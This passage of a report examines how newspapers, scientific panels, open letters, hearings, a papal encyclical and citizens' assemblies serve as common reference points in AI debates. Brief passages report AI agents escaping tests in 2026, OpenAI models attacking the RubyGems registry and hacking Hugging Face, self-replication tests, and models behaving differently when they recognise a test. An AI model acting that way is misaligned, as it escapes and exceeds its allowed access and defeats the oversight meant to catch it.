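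Deals and lawsuits with AI companies give newspapers opposite incentives. A newspaper that receives yearly payments from an AI company could lose them if the company fails or takes offence, while one that is suing benefits if the public comes to see the company as a thief. Newsrooms usually work separately from the departments that sign contracts, and the *Times* mentions its lawsuit in articles about OpenAI, so readers can at least take that interest into account.

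A researcher could test whether the money affects coverage, but comparing the newspapers only as they are today would be misleading. The *Journal* was already much friendlier to AI than the *Times* in 2021–22, before either newspaper had a licensing deal or a lawsuit of this kind. The *Journal* now has large licensing deals and the *Times* has a large lawsuit, so a researcher who looked only at current coverage might attribute the difference to the deals.

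The proper comparison is between changes in each paper's coverage. Suppose the share of articles stressing benefits has since risen from 58% to 65% in the *Journal* and from 38% to 45% in the *Times*. Both would be up seven points, so the deals would not explain the increase. If only the *Journal*'s share had risen, it would be reasonable to suspect the deals, though a new editor might also be the cause. This comparison has become difficult because so many publishers now have a deal with one AI company and a dispute with another that few are left to compare them with.

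The conflict of interest is also much greater on some subjects than on others. Publishers are a party to the dispute over copyright. The illustrator will find newspapers sympathetic, but they have their own reason for describing the problem as unpaid use of valuable material. A generous licence fee might settle the dispute for them, but it would not answer her objection about consent. Publishers have no comparable claim in debates about children's use of chatbots or whether an agent can escape its developer's control.

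Owners may influence coverage more than contracts do. Jeff Bezos owns the *Washington Post* and chairs Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. In 2026 he announced that a third of the newsroom would lose their jobs, and the Reuters Institute notes that the technology reporter who covered Amazon was among them. Since so many others were also cut, this doesn't show an intention to protect Amazon. Bezos also owned the *Post* in 2021–22, when it was the most critical of the three newspapers. But whatever the motive, the newspaper now has fewer people able to investigate its owner's company.

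Larry Ellison's company Oracle builds data centres for OpenAI, and his son runs the firm that owns CBS News. The son's firm agreed in February 2026 to buy the owner of CNN. The press also faces political pressure from Trump, who has sued the *Times* for defamation and whose administration has restricted journalists' access to the Pentagon. A federal judge twice ruled for the *Times* on the access rules, which suggests that a large newspaper can still defend itself in ways that a small website could not.

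AI companies also have a less visible presence in newspapers, through the text their chatbots generate. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026) examined 45,000 opinion pieces in the *Times*, the *Post* and the *Journal*, and found that they were 6.4 times more likely to contain AI-generated text than the same newspapers' news articles. Prominent public figures had signed many of them. The researchers also checked a wider set of 100 flagged articles by hand, and only five disclosed any use of AI. The ratio doesn't measure how common the practice is, and AI detectors make mistakes. Still, opinion pages are where Habermas expects well-known speakers to answer each other. A senator who has a chatbot draft an article on AI regulation may well agree with every word, but readers can't tell which arguments the senator came up with.

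### One story from the companies to Brussels

When AI agents broke out of their tests in 2026, security engineers, people worried about human extinction and European officials all had reason to follow the story. That makes it a good case for checking whether separate groups draw on the same newspaper reporting.

In the main cases, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' attacks themselves, and newspapers then carried the news to people who don't read companies' technical posts. The European Commission learned of some incidents from the press rather than from the reports that companies must send it. The AI Office then sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Bloomberg later reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings, which gave the companies' critics something to argue about before any official announcement.

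So the press connected the companies with the regulator when the official channel had failed. It is less clear whether coverage caused the requests, because the AI Office had only just gained its powers and may have been about to use them anyway.

The discussion in online groups fits Habermas less well. Independent researchers connected the attack on the RubyGems registry to OpenAI's agents. Engineers can learn about and discuss such findings without a newspaper, and they may read the companies' own reports first, since company sites topped Brooks's list of the most-linked AI sites. Everyone may therefore have discussed the same event in the same weeks while relying on different accounts, some written by the companies responsible.

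A researcher could test whether the quality press is a common point of reference by collecting posts from several groups in the two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. They would count how many posts linked to a newspaper, to a company or to neither, then check whether the groups linked to the same articles. Shared links would be weak evidence of deliberation, so the researcher would also have to read the posts to see whether people responded to an article's claims or only used it to illustrate what they already believed.

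A story from the year before followed Habermas's path more closely. On 26 August 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Adam Raine, the 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, had killed himself, and that his parents were suing OpenAI. Google searches for "AI regulation" rose that month. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children. Five days later Raine's father testified in the Senate.

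The newspaper was again only one cause, since the parents' lawsuit would have become public without it and officials were already worried about chatbots and children. But its report focused scattered concern on one named victim and one set of documents that parents, legislators and the company all had to address. The agents' escapes had no such victim. An attack on a software registry is hard to explain to anyone but engineers, so the parent and the resident may never have heard of it, even in a week when newspapers covered it well.

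### How far Habermas's claim holds for AI

Taken literally, the claim that online debate helps democracy only when it gathers around the quality press is wrong about AI. The researchers who traced the RubyGems attack added to public knowledge before any newspaper gave them a common subject. LessWrong's members began to write more about present-day misuse after the release of ChatGPT, which they could try for themselves. Some groups also reach officials directly. Contributors to California's consultation on frontier AI got a reply to their criticisms without needing to interest an editor.

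A weaker version of the claim holds. People outside an issue public, including the officials in charge, often learn what its members know only when a newspaper reports it. Allaham and colleagues point out that reporters helped expose both the Dutch child benefit scandal and the flaws of COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Newspaper articles are also a main source for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that researchers and officials consult. This is close to Rasmussen's position that issues can start anywhere but need media of focus to reach the political system.

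The quality press works best as a common point of reference for events. It is much less able to give people a shared understanding of what those events mean, at least in the United States, where only a quarter of people say they trust the news and the two political sides can read about "AI bias" every week without seeing each other's examples. The press may be a stronger common reference in Denmark or Britain, where a few sources still reach nearly everyone, but none of the studies of AI coverage has followed a story through online groups there.

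The quality press also leaves gaps in its coverage because it relies on events. Newspapers write about AI when a company launches something, a system does damage or someone goes to court. The question of who should pay an AI auditor has so far not been tied to a product, a victim or a leaked document, so editors have little reason to put it on the front page.

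## Scientific assessments, open letters and official bodies as common points of reference

Newspapers usually write about AI in response to an event, and an institution can create one by publishing reports on a fixed schedule. If a scientific panel published a chapter on AI audits every July, editors would have a regular reason to cover audits, even when nothing had gone wrong.

The monthly unemployment figure is already a common point of reference in many countries. Government and opposition quote it against each other, and neither gains much by accusing the statisticians of lying. They still argue about what caused the number and what to do about it. Release dates are known in advance, so people prepare for each figure and compare it with the last. An institution could organise the AI debate in this way only if every group knew of it, opposing sides trusted it and it published regularly.

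### The International AI Safety Report

At a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, 30 countries agreed to set up a scientific assessment of advanced AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Bengio says in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the assessment's design.

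*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full edition, appeared in February and describes how it was produced. More than 30 people wrote it under Bengio's direction. Outside specialists read early drafts. Government nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups then commented on a combined draft, and the writers decided which comments to accept. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the EU, nominated reviewers. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not on the published list.

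People from opposing camps contributed to the report. Two of the senior advisers, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Another adviser, Arvind Narayanan, and one of the writers, Sayash Kapoor, have jointly argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will arrive slowly. Their involvement makes it harder to dismiss the report as the work of doomsayers. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI's effects on society, reviewed the draft.

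In October 2025, Bengio, the report's chair, signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence. Readers who oppose a prohibition may doubt that he can direct a neutral summary. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent his views, but he has ultimate responsibility for it.

The text itself is the best check on fairness, and it seems fair on the most disputed subject, loss of control. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly", with some experts calling it implausible and others taking even extinction seriously. They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to act against people's wishes, and where people will deploy them. They treat jobs the same way, explaining that economists who expect modest effects and those who expect much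 lower wages disagree partly over whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people.

This helps deliberation because two people who disagree can work out which assumption divides them. But the report does not indicate how many experts hold each view on loss of control, so both sides can quote it and claim that theirs is the mainstream view.

There is also little sign that experts have moved closer to agreement on the pace of AI progress. An interim version, which the UK government published in 2024, described experts as divided over whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues still think progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

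The 2026 edition also covers less than the first. To concentrate on frontier risks, it leaves out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition discussed. It has a chapter on cyberattacks for the security engineer and some pages on AI companions for the parent, but little about the concerns of the illustrator or the woman who lives beside the planned data centre.

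A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The report used evidence from before December 2025 and concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. Five months after it was published, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The attack doesn't necessarily contradict the report, which defines loss of control as a situation with no clear way back, but the report gave no help to people arguing about the attack in July.

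### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's scientific panel takes up some of the subjects that the safety report dropped, including discrimination and the environment. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, in a resolution that also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) explains. (The ITU is the UN's telecommunications agency.)

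The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, after about three months of work. The panel has 40 members from 37 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. The General Assembly appointed them for three years, but they serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. The report represents a "broad consensus", so members did not have to endorse every point.

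Secretary-General António Guterres overstated what is known about several subjects when he declared at the launch that "[w]e can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, 2026). The panel could not reach a clear conclusion about jobs, for example. It cites one study in which employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by about 15%, relative to others, in the occupations most exposed to AI, and another from Denmark that found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

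The panel would also give limited help to a legislator who wanted to know who should pay an AI auditor. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, but found little evidence on whether they work. It also found that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it cannot examine the promise that Trump and Xi reportedly made about human control of military decisions.

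The two assessments are less independent than they look. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Two more of its members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the safety report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly. Agreement between the two assessments therefore doesn't amount to two separate confirmations. Finlay (2026) argues in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that such efforts have mostly worked in isolation, which is the opposite problem. That matters here because if every group had its own assessment, none would be a common point of reference. Finlay mentions a research agenda agreed in Singapore and a forthcoming report from the global South, and wants the UN process to connect all these efforts.

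The UN report's warning that clear evidence about AI may arrive too late to act on reached very different readers at the same time. Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, covered it in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026); Capital FM, a Kenyan broadcaster, in *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*; and Engadget, an American technology site, in *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. But Xinhua and Capital FM printed the same quotations from Bengio and Ressa, which came from the panel's press release, and coverage of this kind makes an institution known without testing its claims.

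The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments, technology companies, academics and civil society groups attended, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The Dialogue's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss international cooperation and share lessons. It does not include making rules, so no government had to accept or reject any of the findings.

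The panel's next annual report will go to a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that the panel's working groups report every six months. The panel has instead planned shorter briefs on urgent subjects, including child safety and the environment, which might interest readers other than security engineers.

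### Facts and values

Guterres wants the panel to help countries "move from philosophical debates to technical coordination", according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance*. One objection is that experts can settle facts but have no special authority over values. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that questions such as how states should attract private investment in AI are political, however the panel describes its mandate. He thinks the panel assumes that the worldwide spread of AI is desirable, even though that spread could make poorer countries more dependent on the companies whose power the panel warns about.

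The panel's own text partly supports him. The panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy, yet it calls a permanent UN platform for talks between developers, states and scientists "one promising option". This is advice from a UN body, though it may be good advice.

A defender of the panel can reply that many political disputes are partly factual. Researchers could find out, perhaps from experience in accounting, whether auditors are more lenient with AI companies that pay them. Their research could not settle how much leniency is acceptable in exchange for a single national rulebook, but legislators who accepted the same finding would at least have to argue openly about that trade-off.

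This reply is convincing about a panel's answers but not about its choice of questions. A panel that studies how to spread AI, but never whether to, has made a political decision before collecting any evidence. One remedy is to let people outside the panel help choose the questions, and campaigners have asked for citizens' input at the UN.

### What the IPCC did for the climate debate

The IPCC, founded in 1988, is the model for both AI assessments. Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. Neither AI assessment has this step, so both can publish faster and no government can weaken the wording, but a government that dislikes the findings loses little by ignoring them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes this as a balance between scientific credibility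 and political legitimacy, and warns that institutions that lose that balance "wither".

The IPCC also uses a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Bengio and colleagues offer nothing comparable for loss of control. Perhaps they can't, since climate scientists have long temperature records, while nobody has observed an AI system escaping all control.

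Americans divided along party lines over climate change between the late 1990s and 2008, although the IPCC published two major assessments in that period. In "A Widening Gap" (2008), Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright compared Gallup polls over the decade. In the late 1990s, just under half of both Democrats and Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans. These polls can't show that the reports failed, because the gap might have grown wider without them, and politicians and the fossil fuel industry were campaigning on the issue at the same time.

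In an experiment with more than 10,000 participants in 27 countries, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Those participants became slightly more convinced and slightly more worried, but no more supportive of public action. An AI panel would struggle to have even that effect, because it has no comparable figure to report on the most disputed questions.

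A common point of reference can help a debate without producing agreement. Diplomats negotiate over IPCC findings, campaigners quote them, and sceptics look for mistakes in them, so all three discuss the same claims. That would improve the AI debate, in which people can follow the subject closely for a year without encountering each other's arguments.

### Open letters

Organisers can write an open letter in a week and choose when to publish it, so letters can respond to events much faster than a panel can. Three letters have drawn particular attention.

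| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Request | Pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months | Give the risk of extinction the priority of pandemics and nuclear war | Prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and public support |
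| Well-known signatories | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei | Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry |

According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the pause letter made headlines but did not change the industry's pace. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, within four months of signing the letter.

The extinction statement was a single sentence that asked for no particular measure, so the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic could easily sign it and continue building AI. It was also easy to quote. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual speech to the European Parliament and proposed a body for AI modelled on the IPCC. The sentence gave politicians common words for the problem, though they may well have been planning such a body already.

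The 2025 statement had more than 700 signatories when it launched on 22 October, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the total later passed 50,000. The organisers' press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the former Irish president Mary Robinson among the first to sign. The Future of Life Institute recorded coverage by both Fox and the *Guardian*, whose audiences rarely hear the same opinion presented favourably.

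No government has imposed the prohibition. The United States and China have since named their talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but its stated aims are shared testing practices and warnings about incidents.

Critics can fairly object that letters favour the famous. Bloomberg Government's headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), put the prince before a Nobel laureate who had spent his career on the subject. The organisers could reply that fame is how a letter reaches people who never read about AI, and that Bannon's followers would not have listened to Hinton. This is a good answer about attention, but Prince Harry's signature is not evidence either way about whether superintelligence is dangerous. An ordinary signatory such as the illustrator can sign the letter but can't change its text.

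The 2025 text also depends on institutions that don't exist yet. It would lift the prohibition once there is "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in", but someone would have to decide when scientists agree and how to measure public support. The safety report could one day help determine whether scientists agree.

Letters also come at irregular intervals. The Future of Life Institute published its two letters 31 months apart, and employees of AI companies published their own in July 2026. People therefore can't prepare for the next letter or check what happened after the last one, as they do with regularly published unemployment figures.

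### Government AI institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. People who disagree about much else can refer to the results. In 2025 the British institute tested two models on the steps an AI system would need to copy itself to other computers. Bengio and colleagues report that the models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent on other tasks. People who fear a loss of control and those who are sceptical of it can discuss the same test, even if they emphasise different results.

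The institutes' weakness is that they depend on companies for access. The UN panel notes that outsiders usually lack the access needed for one promising method, which looks for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal workings. A company could also stop cooperating after an embarrassing result. Testing is also difficult because some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

Laws can make evaluators less dependent on companies for access to models. The European Commission has been able to evaluate models on its own authority since August 2026, so a developer who refuses it access risks a fine. Institutes without such powers can still publish what they asked to see and what the company withheld, so readers can judge how much to trust a reassuring result.

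### Parliamentary hearings

At a hearing, opponents answer questions in the same room and on the public record, so anyone can later ask them why their positions changed. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee beside Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of the AI industry's claims, and both supported a new agency to license powerful models. Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

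Legislators choose the witnesses, however, and may prefer people who will make news or support a bill the legislators have already written. In the US Congress the minority party can usually call witnesses too, which guards against hearing only one party's side but does less for people neither party thinks to invite. For example, Adam Raine's father testified about chatbots only after his son's death had become national news.

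### The Pope's encyclical

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on AI. He asked for stricter national and international regulation of AI companies and for individuals and communities to help shape the technology, according to Michigan Public's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026). A pope can discuss values openly, which the scientific panels try to avoid doing.

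The encyclical reached readers on both sides of American politics. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Pope Leo urges significant regulation to disarm AI* (2026) and the left-wing Truthout's *Pope Leo Issues Encyclical Warning of AI's Potential Dangers If Left Unregulated* (2026) both led with Pope Leo's call for regulation. This shared emphasis is unusual, since left- and right-leaning outlets have often identified entirely different victims when writing about "AI bias".

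The Pope's office gives people who don't share his faith no reason to accept his conclusion, though they can still weigh his arguments. His independence from the industry is also open to question. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation, and the Vatican has held talks with technology executives for nearly a decade, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. These contacts don't show that Leo follows the industry's wishes, and he did ask for tighter control of companies like Olah's.

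The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compares Pope Leo's encyclical with Pope Francis's campaign on climate change, a discouraging precedent. Nan Li, Joseph Hilgard and colleagues (2016) surveyed Americans before and after Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. Among people who had heard of it, liberals were more concerned about climate change and conservatives less concerned, and conservative Catholics tended to rate the Pope as less credible on the subject. Leo may do better, because majorities of both parties already say the government is doing too little to regulate AI, whereas Americans had been divided over climate change for years before Francis wrote.

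## Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly is a body of residents chosen by lot to mirror the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Its members may never have thought about AI before, whereas scientific panels, hearings and open letters mostly collect the views of people who already have some standing in the AI debate. A lottery could bring together an illustrator, a parent, an engineer and someone living beside a data centre, who are unlikely to encounter one another through what they read.

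Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held an assembly in May and June 2026 on how the county government should use AI. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, which organised it, knows of no earlier civic assembly on the subject. Local reporters followed it closely, so there is a public record of each step.

### Choosing the members

According to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters to addresses from voter and tax records, and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations to reach people without a permanent address. A computer program then selected 40 of the people who replied, so that the group matched the county in age, gender, race and place of residence. Members received $500 for about 40 hours, which is less than Washington State's minimum wage, but the payment and free childcare made attending easier for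 people who couldn't otherwise give up three weekends.

Balancing the group corrects only for the characteristics that organisers measure. Suppose half the county is worried about AI, and 2% of worried people answer the letter but only 1% of everyone else. Two-thirds of the volunteers will be worried, and a draw balanced by age and race will leave that proportion about the same. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking volunteers what they think of the subject and balancing on the answers, as the British parliament's climate assembly did in 2020.

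A recruiter can also ignore the procedure. In 2018, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly removed seven members because a polling company's recruiter had signed them up through acquaintances.

In Snohomish County, 32 of the assembly's 40 members came on the first day and 29 finished. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and other summaries still describe an assembly of 40 residents. The difference matters because nobody has published who dropped out. If the 11 who did not finish were mostly parents of young children, for example, the final group no longer mirrored the county.

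### Evidence and discussion

The organisers choose the question, which they call the remit, and usually the experts. Members in Snohomish heard from University of Washington specialists, a law professor, a former prime minister of Norway, a city councillor who also works for Dell, and Al Hleileh, who heads the government purchasing business Civic Marketplace. Barrett and Greene, who wrote their admiring account in partnership with Civic Marketplace, don't list every speaker, but those they name include two people from technology businesses and nobody from a trade union or an environmental group.

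The narrow remit caused the most open complaint. Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* that Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, wanted to discuss the environmental effects of AI and felt that facilitators kept steering her back to the question. Youngblood replied that the council needed guidance on that particular question. An assembly that tries to cover every subject probably won't recommend anything useful, but the people who write the question can keep an awkward subject out of the discussion without having to argue about it.

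Members talked in pairs, at tables of eight and as a full group, and facilitators moved them around. Mixing the groups stops one confident speaker from dominating the same seven people for three weekends, but it can't remove differences in knowledge. Some members built software for a living, while others arrived not knowing what a large language model was.

On the second weekend, participants also acted out scenes. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes one in which a caller tried to report a heart attack to an AI telephone system that did not recognize the danger. The scene may have helped people imagine dealing with a bad system, but it was also a vivid argument against a system the county does not have, since its real emergency tool only suggests questions to a human operator.

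### The vote and the county's response

Members drafted more than 50 recommendations and voted on them anonymously. Each needed 80% support to pass, so six people could block one if all 29 voted. The 35 that passed included audits whose frequency depends on a system's risk, a plain notice whenever residents are dealing with AI, and an oversight board of experts, residents and county employees.

The high threshold means that approved recommendations have broad support, but it also favours statements that are hard to oppose. The only unanimous recommendation was, roughly, that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution. Members had argued over harder questions, such as whether the county should drop a system when its error rate passes 5% or 15%, and whether AI may replace existing staff. A council would learn more about where residents disagree from the failed proposals than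 from the approved ones.

Some members changed or at least softened their views. Hillary Moralez told Sanford that she had come hoping to "stop everything" and now better understood how other people use AI. A software engineer said he had begun to think about fairness as well as efficiency. These are only two people, and neither the organisers nor the reporters have published a survey of members' opinions before and after the assembly.

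The assembly presented its report to the county council on 8 July, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that the council formally recognised the work. Jared Mead, one of the two councillors behind the project, had said that the council probably couldn't adopt every recommendation but that he would be disappointed if it filed them away. No report of a council vote on any of the 35 recommendations has turned up since.

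Newspapers and broadcasters also played a part. Youngblood credits the choice of subject to articles by Cascade PBS and KNKX about city officials who used ChatGPT for government work. The reported dates complicate her account. HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026) dates the council's 3–1 vote for an assembly to July 2025, while New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* dates the reporting to August. Whatever the order, professional journalists supplied much of what the assembly had to discuss, and one of them answered members' questions in person.

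### Belgium, Switzerland and Taiwan

Belgium held a national panel on AI in the first half of 2024, while it chaired the Council of the European Union. Agence Europe (2024) reported that 16,000 invitations drew 60 participants, who first met on 24–25 February. The foreign ministry organised the panel and chose the topic. Mehr Demokratie's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) lists the panel's nine key messages, the first of which was that AI should assist workers and not replace them.

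Politicians and companies received the panel's results on 25 May, four days after EU governments had given the AI Act their final approval, which was too late to change the law. Press Club Brussels noted that the members cared about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment, and thought EU policy did not sufficiently cover either. If the ministry had held the panel a year earlier, legislators would have had these objections to answer before the law was final.

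An assembly of 40 people met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 and made 20 proposals. These appear in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), alongside a survey of 734 residents. Two universities, EPFL (through its AI Center) and the University of Geneva, organised the assembly, so no public authority had promised to respond to the proposals.

Taiwan's exercise was much larger. In 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do about fraudulent advertisements, many of which used deepfakes. It then selected 447 people, who talked in online groups of ten with software as the only facilitator. Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says members had to convince the other nine people in their group before an idea could go further. Automated facilitation removes the risk that a human moderator favours one side,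 but whoever designed the software could still introduce bias.

In July 2024, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large online platforms to verify their advertisers. This is the quickest apparent result of any public deliberation on AI. However, fraud was already a major political issue, and the government might have proposed much the same law without the assembly of 447 citizens.

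### Deliberative polls

The Taiwanese exercise was partly a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed and now runs from Stanford University. Members of a random sample answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups, question experts and answer the same questionnaire again. The result is the change in their individual, confidential answers, not a vote on a joint text, so they feel less pressure to agree.

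A good deliberative poll also has a control group that answers both questionnaires without joining the discussion. If support for AI audits rises from 50% to 60% among participants and from 50% to 53% in the control group, the discussion accounts for about seven points and the news for three. Snohomish had no control group.

In 2023 Stanford ran such a poll with Meta on how chatbots should behave, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities in every country accepted chatbots that act like humans or remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. Participants also ended somewhat more positive about AI than they began. This may be because learning about AI made them less afraid of it, but Meta sells chatbots, paid for the exercise and had a say in the questions. The shift would be more credible if a critic of the industry had commissioned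 the same poll and got the same result. Stanford ran a second poll with Meta, on AI agents, in five other countries, and in 2025 it set up a forum on agents with several companies.

The polls with companies have an advantage over the Belgian panel because the sponsor can act on the result the next day. But the sponsor can also ignore the result, and voters cannot punish it.

### Why nobody has asked about the frontier

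All these exercises dealt mainly with how people and institutions use AI. No sponsor asked participants whether a company should train a more powerful model, or who may stop a release. Sponsors naturally ask about decisions they can make themselves. Snohomish County, for example, has no authority over what OpenAI trains, but it can decide which software its staff use.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, had the power to regulate an earlier frontier technology, recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species. When Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for this research in 1976, the city set up a review board that included a nurse, a nun and an engineer. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts that the board recommended allowing the research under safeguards after months of hearings. The city council turned the advice into law in early 1977.

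The city manager appointed the board's members, so it was not strictly a citizens' assembly. Observer also credits the clear rules with making Cambridge a centre of biotechnology, though having Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology nearby surely helped. Still, people without scientific training reached a workable decision about a danger on which scientists disagreed. A county could use the same process today for a planned data centre, and the resident's objection about water would then be central to the discussion.

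### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang suggested random selection for AI governance in 2023, with Andrew Sorota. After the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed a worldwide citizens' assembly on frontier AI, independent of companies and governments, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026).

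They begin by explaining why companies that say they want to slow down keep racing. They compare the situation to Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Each hunter prefers the stag and takes the hare only for fear that someone else will. For AI companies, the stag is frontier AI development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

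Invented numbers make the logic clearer. The table gives the value to one company of each outcome.

| | All rivals slow down | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 3 |

If the company thinks there is a probability *p* that all its rivals will slow down, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3. It should slow down only if *p* is above 75%. If it has five rivals who decide independently, each must be about 94.4% likely to slow down for there to be a 75% chance that all five do. So a company can sincerely want a slowdown, think each rival is 90% likely to slow down, and still race.

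Players in a game like this don't need to be forced to cooperate, because none of them wants to defect once they feel sure of the others. They need assurance, which Landemore and Tang divide into verification and a witness whom everyone believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which could provide the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply. Even an honest evaluator may therefore fail to reassure a competitor, and is even less likely to reassure the government in Beijing. The assembly is meant to serve as the witness that all of them can believe.

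Much depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. If the 3 in the lower left of the table were a 5, a company would gain more by racing while everyone else slowed down than by slowing down with them. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the others did, which is a prisoner's dilemma, and a witness couldn't help. Landemore and Tang reply that a lead in unsafe AI might ruin the leader too. Someone who thinks that unlikely, as Marc Andreessen does, will put a 5 in the table. The proposal therefore works best among people who already accept much of the case for caution.

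An assembly would also struggle to be a credible witness in practice, because its members can't inspect a training run themselves. They would rely on evaluators' reports, and so would still depend on the companies unless the assembly appoints the evaluators and sets the thresholds. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay from August 2026, argues that assemblies can develop norms about safety and responsibility but are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, partly because sharing the details could itself be dangerous. It also describes a conflict between the need for speed in emergencies and the slowness of deliberation. An assembly could avoid that conflict by deciding in advance what should trigger a pause and leaving others to apply the rule.

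Representing the whole world is also difficult. In an assembly of 100 people selected in proportion to population, about 17 would come from China and four from the United States. The US government might object to having so few American members. It might also doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely, or that the Chinese government would let organisers choose them at random.

A global assembly of 100 members has already met online, in 2021, to discuss the climate. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes work on a permanent successor, also starting with climate. Nobody has yet tested whether a government would change its policy because of a global assembly.

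### A citizens' track at the United Nations

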